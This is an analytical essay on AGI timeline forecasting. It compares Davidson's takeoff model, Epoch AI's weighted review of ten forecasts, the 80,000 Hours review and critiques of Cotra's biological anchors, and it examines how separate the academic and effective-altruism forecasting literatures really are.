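### What Davidson's model adds

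Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy includes AI's effect on its own development, which the calculation above leaves out until AI arrives. In the model, progress speeds up as AI takes over some AI research, which allows AI to take over more of it. Sarma and colleagues describe the main inputs as how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware costs fall and how fast training becomes more efficient.

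In a simplified version, if AI does a share *f* of research tasks at almost no cost and people move to the remaining tasks, research could run up to 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Suppose AI is three orders of magnitude short of the requirement. At a constant 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, closing the gap takes five years. Now suppose only algorithmic progress speeds up, and AI does none of the research during the first order of magnitude, half during the second and 80 per cent during the third. Yearly growth is then 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4 orders of magnitude in turn, and the gap closes in about 3.6 years. The last order of magnitude takes less than nine months, compared with 20 months for the first.

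Davidson's own model is far more detailed. Under a wide range of assumptions, it gives perhaps a few years between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can fully replace researchers. It also implies that the world would often be substantially transformed before AI could do everything a person can.

The new inputs largely determine the model's answer, but nobody has measured them well. Doubling research labour may not double progress if researchers are waiting for computers to run their experiments. Still, readers can use the model to see what two people disagree about when one expects a sudden jump and the other expects gradual change.

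### Epoch's review and its two dates

In 2023, Epoch AI published a literature review of ten forecasts, five from explicit models and five from people's overall judgment. Epoch AI asked eight staff members how much they trusted each forecast and averaged their answers. The weights in the table apply within each group of five.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
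| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Economic phase transitions | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Counting past insights | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal view, 2022 | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
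| Karnofsky's personal view | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |

Combining the models gave a median of 2089, and combining the judgments gave 2045.

Semi-informative priors, another of Davidson's methods, explains much of the difference. It uses no information about how AI works and treats each past year of research as a failed attempt. In the simplest version, if the chance of success in the first year was *p*, then the chance in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). From the field's founding in 1956 to 2020, there were 64 failures. If *p* was one half, as the classical rule assumes, the chance of success by 2036 is 20 per cent. But nobody in 1956 should have put the chance of success within a year that high. If *p* was 1 in 100, the chance by 2036 is 9 per cent, and if it was 1 in 300, it is 4 per cent. Davidson also tried counting attempts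 by the amount of research or compute.

This is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it makes almost no use of what AI systems can now do. The phase-transition model is similar. It estimates how many times the world economy will double before the next change as large as the industrial revolution. Much of the difference between the 2089 and 2045 estimates therefore comes from whether they reason from recent progress in AI or from how rarely such large changes have happened in the past.

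The 2089 figure depends heavily on who assigned the weights to the five models. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83 per cent of the weight and another gave it 14 per cent. Applied to the published probabilities, the first person's weights imply about a 68 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2100, and the second person's imply about 33 per cent.

Epoch AI also combined the two groups differently. It took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, reasoning that each model rests on its own assumptions and that its weight is the chance that those assumptions are right. For the judgments, it took the geometric mean of the odds, so forecasts of 50 and 90 per cent (odds of 1 and 9) would combine to odds of 3, or 75 per cent, rather than the plain average of 70 per cent. Using different methods is defensible, but it means that the two dates are not quite comparable. The ten forecasts also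 did not all have the same target. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, was predicting a machine that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which is a much narrower target than an industrial revolution.

Some of the probabilities are Epoch AI's own extrapolations. Holden Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two figures. The curve implies a 10 per cent chance by 2024 and 24 per cent by 2030, which seem too high to reflect his view, given that he wrote "more than 10%" for 2036. Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important parts of his view.

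### The 80,000 Hours review

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, published *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which it has since updated. The review leaves out compute-centred models and compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving. Its summary table gives 2026 for leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

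The review lists the weaknesses of each group of forecasters. Company leaders know the most about unreleased systems but gain from optimism, while the superforecasters made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and knew less about AI. It concludes that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030, and that none of them seems especially reliable.

The review argues that this should still worry people, because nobody would board an aeroplane that 30 per cent of experts expected to explode. The comparison is persuasive for precautions as easy as taking a later flight, but for expensive policies the difference between 2027 and 2047 matters.

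### Where compute-based forecasts stood in 2026

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that compute models rerun with newer trends give central estimates of around 2030. They refer to "analyses" but cite only one, a 2025 newsletter post whose title concerns Davidson's model. The faster growth in compute and algorithms is better established than any date derived from it.

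*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges that Cotra's date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and puts the main range of current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It also credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and finds that most of the assumptions her critics attacked have held up. If that is right, the framework was sounder than the date it produced, and the error came from inputs that assumed progress would be too slow.

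One sound defence of the original date is that her target was a tenfold rise in economic growth, which is far more demanding than most definitions of AGI. But that target also makes the forecast less useful to readers who took it as a date for AGI.

Some forecasts have moved later. In February 2026 the Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033, and 80,000 Hours notes that both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. The 80,000 Hours summary table still shows the older figure, which gives an earlier date.

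### The two literatures side by side

The academic column below covers journal articles and reviews from research institutions such as RAND.

| | Academic work | Syntheses of compute models and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Varied: tasks, jobs, HLMI, research needs | Transformative AI or AGI |
| Evidence | Surveys, Delphi panels, cost trends, old forecasts | Compute, hardware prices, algorithms, forecasters' judgments |
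| Treatment of experts | Usually counts each respondent equally | Reviewers decide whom to trust |
| Form of uncertainty | Spread of answers, past error rates, verbal warnings | Probabilities for given years |
| Review process | Referees or institutional checks before publication | Public drafts, invited reviews and forum comments |
| Speed of updating | Often years, with few revisions | Often months, but unevenly |
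| Kind of conclusion | Priorities, cautions and advice on preparing | A median year or a range |

The treatment of experts differs more than the table shows. In its review, Epoch AI gave eight Samotsvety forecasters five times the weight of a survey of 738 AI researchers, and gave Cotra alone twice the survey's weight. Its staff knew and trusted Samotsvety's record on other questions, and some of them doubted the survey because of its 17 per cent response rate. Those are reasonable grounds, but nobody had shown that a good record on short-range questions carries over to AGI, so the weights rest on the staff's judgment of whose opinions to trust.

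Public review and journal peer review also catch different problems. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) appeared on LessWrong in September 2020 with a warning that it might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Readers could open the calculation, change its inputs and see what other people had entered. Journal referees seldom get this much material, and their reports usually stay private.

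Reviews of Cotra's draft are in a public folder. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes one by the economist David Roodman, who objected mainly to the draft's "ecumenical" approach. The post discusses an alternative that combines two estimates of the same quantity according to their precision. For example, one anchor might imply 10^30 FLOP and another 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If either anchor might be the right one, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 4.5 orders of magnitude. If both are noisy measurements of the same quantity, combining them reduces it to 1.4. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the first corresponds to an uncertainty of seven and a half years and the second to less than two and a half. Cotra's anchors look more like rival theories than repeated measurements, so the wider spread seems right, but a reader who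 sees only the final date can't tell which method was used.

### Who gives dates and who gives cautions

Academic reviews tend to offer priorities and warnings, while compute-based syntheses tend to offer dates. In the 2021 agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked research questions and doubted the value of existing timelines. RAND's review reports other people's dates without endorsing any. Epoch AI, by contrast, published a combined median date, specified to the year.

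There are substantial exceptions, however. The European assessment published by RAND, an established research institution, gave a date range, describing AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. Academic journals have also published many individual surveys that give dates, including the 2018 conference survey in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Meanwhile, the 80,000 Hours review concludes cautiously, and Open Philanthropy's study of long-range forecasting gave reasons for doubt and no timeline.

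The generalisation fits the best-known reviews fairly well, but it fits the two literatures as a whole rather poorly. Part of the contrast comes from comparing different kinds of document. Cotra built a model to estimate a date, while the 2021 agenda was written to help researchers choose projects. It would be fairer to compare Cotra's model with academic models of AGI's arrival, but journals have published very few of them.

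### The case against the compute models

The most serious criticism is that the important inputs are untested and few people have tried to test them. Sarma and colleagues contrast the field with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where rival teams have spent decades correcting each other's models. They also cite critics who think that uncertainty about a few inputs, such as how much of the brain's activity matters for intelligence, may outweigh everything else in the model. Someone who disagrees about those inputs has little reason to be persuaded by the result, even after two hundred pages of careful calculation, which may make the answer look more certain than it is.

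Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the more basic objection that the compute a brain or evolution used is weak evidence of how much an artificial design would need. Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's argument addressed assumptions about how AI would be developed that Cotra had explicitly not made.

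In a blog post that shares the title *Forecasting Transformative AI* with the 2018 survey, Karnofsky admits that the method has little history compared with climate modelling, but defends it as the best available way to get an estimate. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he also accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised, but values the method for setting rough limits on when transformative AI is likely.

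The forecast has some force as an upper limit. If developers will be able to match even very high estimates of the compute required within this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is many centuries away. An arrival in the early 2030s would not count much against Cotra's forecast either, since she gave an 18 per cent chance by 2036. But the upper limit holds only if that much compute is sufficient for transformative AI, which sceptics dispute. A range wide enough to be unlikely to be wrong is also of little help to an official choosing between a five-year plan and a thirty-year one. Karnofsky's defence supports the argument that advanced AI deserves attention now, but it does not justify relying on the median year, which is what most people quote.

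### The case against the academic work

Someone who uses compute models could reply that academic work is slow, relies on small panels and often leaves decision-makers without a number. The complaint about speed is easy to support, since Grace's team surveyed researchers in 2023 and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025. The forecast date can move by 13 years between surveys, so a two-year delay can make an article out of date before it is published.

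Quick updates can remove the record of earlier forecasts. Samotsvety moved its forecast much earlier within months, and Epoch AI replaced the old figures in its review. That kept the page current, but a reader who wants to know how a group's views have changed also needs the old figures, which a journal would preserve. The syntheses are also not reliably up to date, as the old Metaculus figure in the 80,000 Hours table shows.

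The complaint about small panels is also true, since only twelve people rated the questions in the 2021 agenda. But it applies to both of Epoch AI's combined dates as well, because Epoch AI's weights came from eight people who worked in the same organisation, and Samotsvety's forecast came from another eight. The surveys of AI researchers have the largest samples in the debate.

The strongest complaint is the lack of a usable estimate. Officials choosing expensive policies have to act on some probability of early AGI, and writing that probability down at least lets colleagues see where it might be wrong.

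Academics reply that a poorly supported estimate can do more harm than none, because people remember "2050" and forget the range around it. That is a good argument against publishing a median alone, but it does little to rule out a wide range published with its assumptions. Academics could publish such ranges more often, for example by giving the chance of AGI by 2035 under three different views of whether present methods are enough. Officials could then decide which view they find most convincing.

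### How separate the two literatures are

The two literatures are barely separate on the question of when AGI will arrive, because some of the same people are involved in both. Katja Grace's surveys are both AI Impacts projects and journal articles, and Cotra commented on RAND's review. The 2021 agenda's panel was anonymous, but when its authors announced the preprint on LessWrong, they described most of the panellists as members of that community.

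They also share sources. At least ten of the 105 works in the agenda's reference list came from Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Yudkowsky co-founded), LessWrong and its sister forum, or an effective altruism conference. The 80,000 Hours review and RAND's review both rely on Grace's 2023 survey, Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. RAND's review also cites the 80,000 Hours review as evidence that expert timelines have become shorter, so the two reviews' agreement about that shift is partly not independent.

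None of the ten forecasts in Epoch AI's review came from a technology-forecasting journal. The two models that together received 78 per cent of the weight both came from Open Philanthropy, as did the personal views of Cotra and Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy has also funded Epoch AI. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, adds that the foundation asked Cotra for her report and probably holds most of the money in AI safety. This means that a small group decided which models were built and which ones reviewers took seriously. None of this suggests that a funder dictated anyone's forecasts, and Cotra's harshest critics included people from the same community.

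The literatures are much more separate on how well forecasting methods work. The experiments on Delphi, the hindcasts of technology costs and the Army laboratory's check of old military forecasts have little or no connection to effective altruism. These studies addressed other questions, so the researchers had no stake in whether AGI comes early or late. The compute-based syntheses use this evidence least, although Open Philanthropy did commission one of the studies of old forecasts.

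The dates from AI Impacts' surveys (2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the December 2024 round), Metaculus (2033) and the compute-based forecast (around 2030) should therefore count as overlapping interpretations of the same evidence by people who read each other's work. A team outside this group would provide better evidence if it built its own model and chose the inputs before looking at the existing dates.
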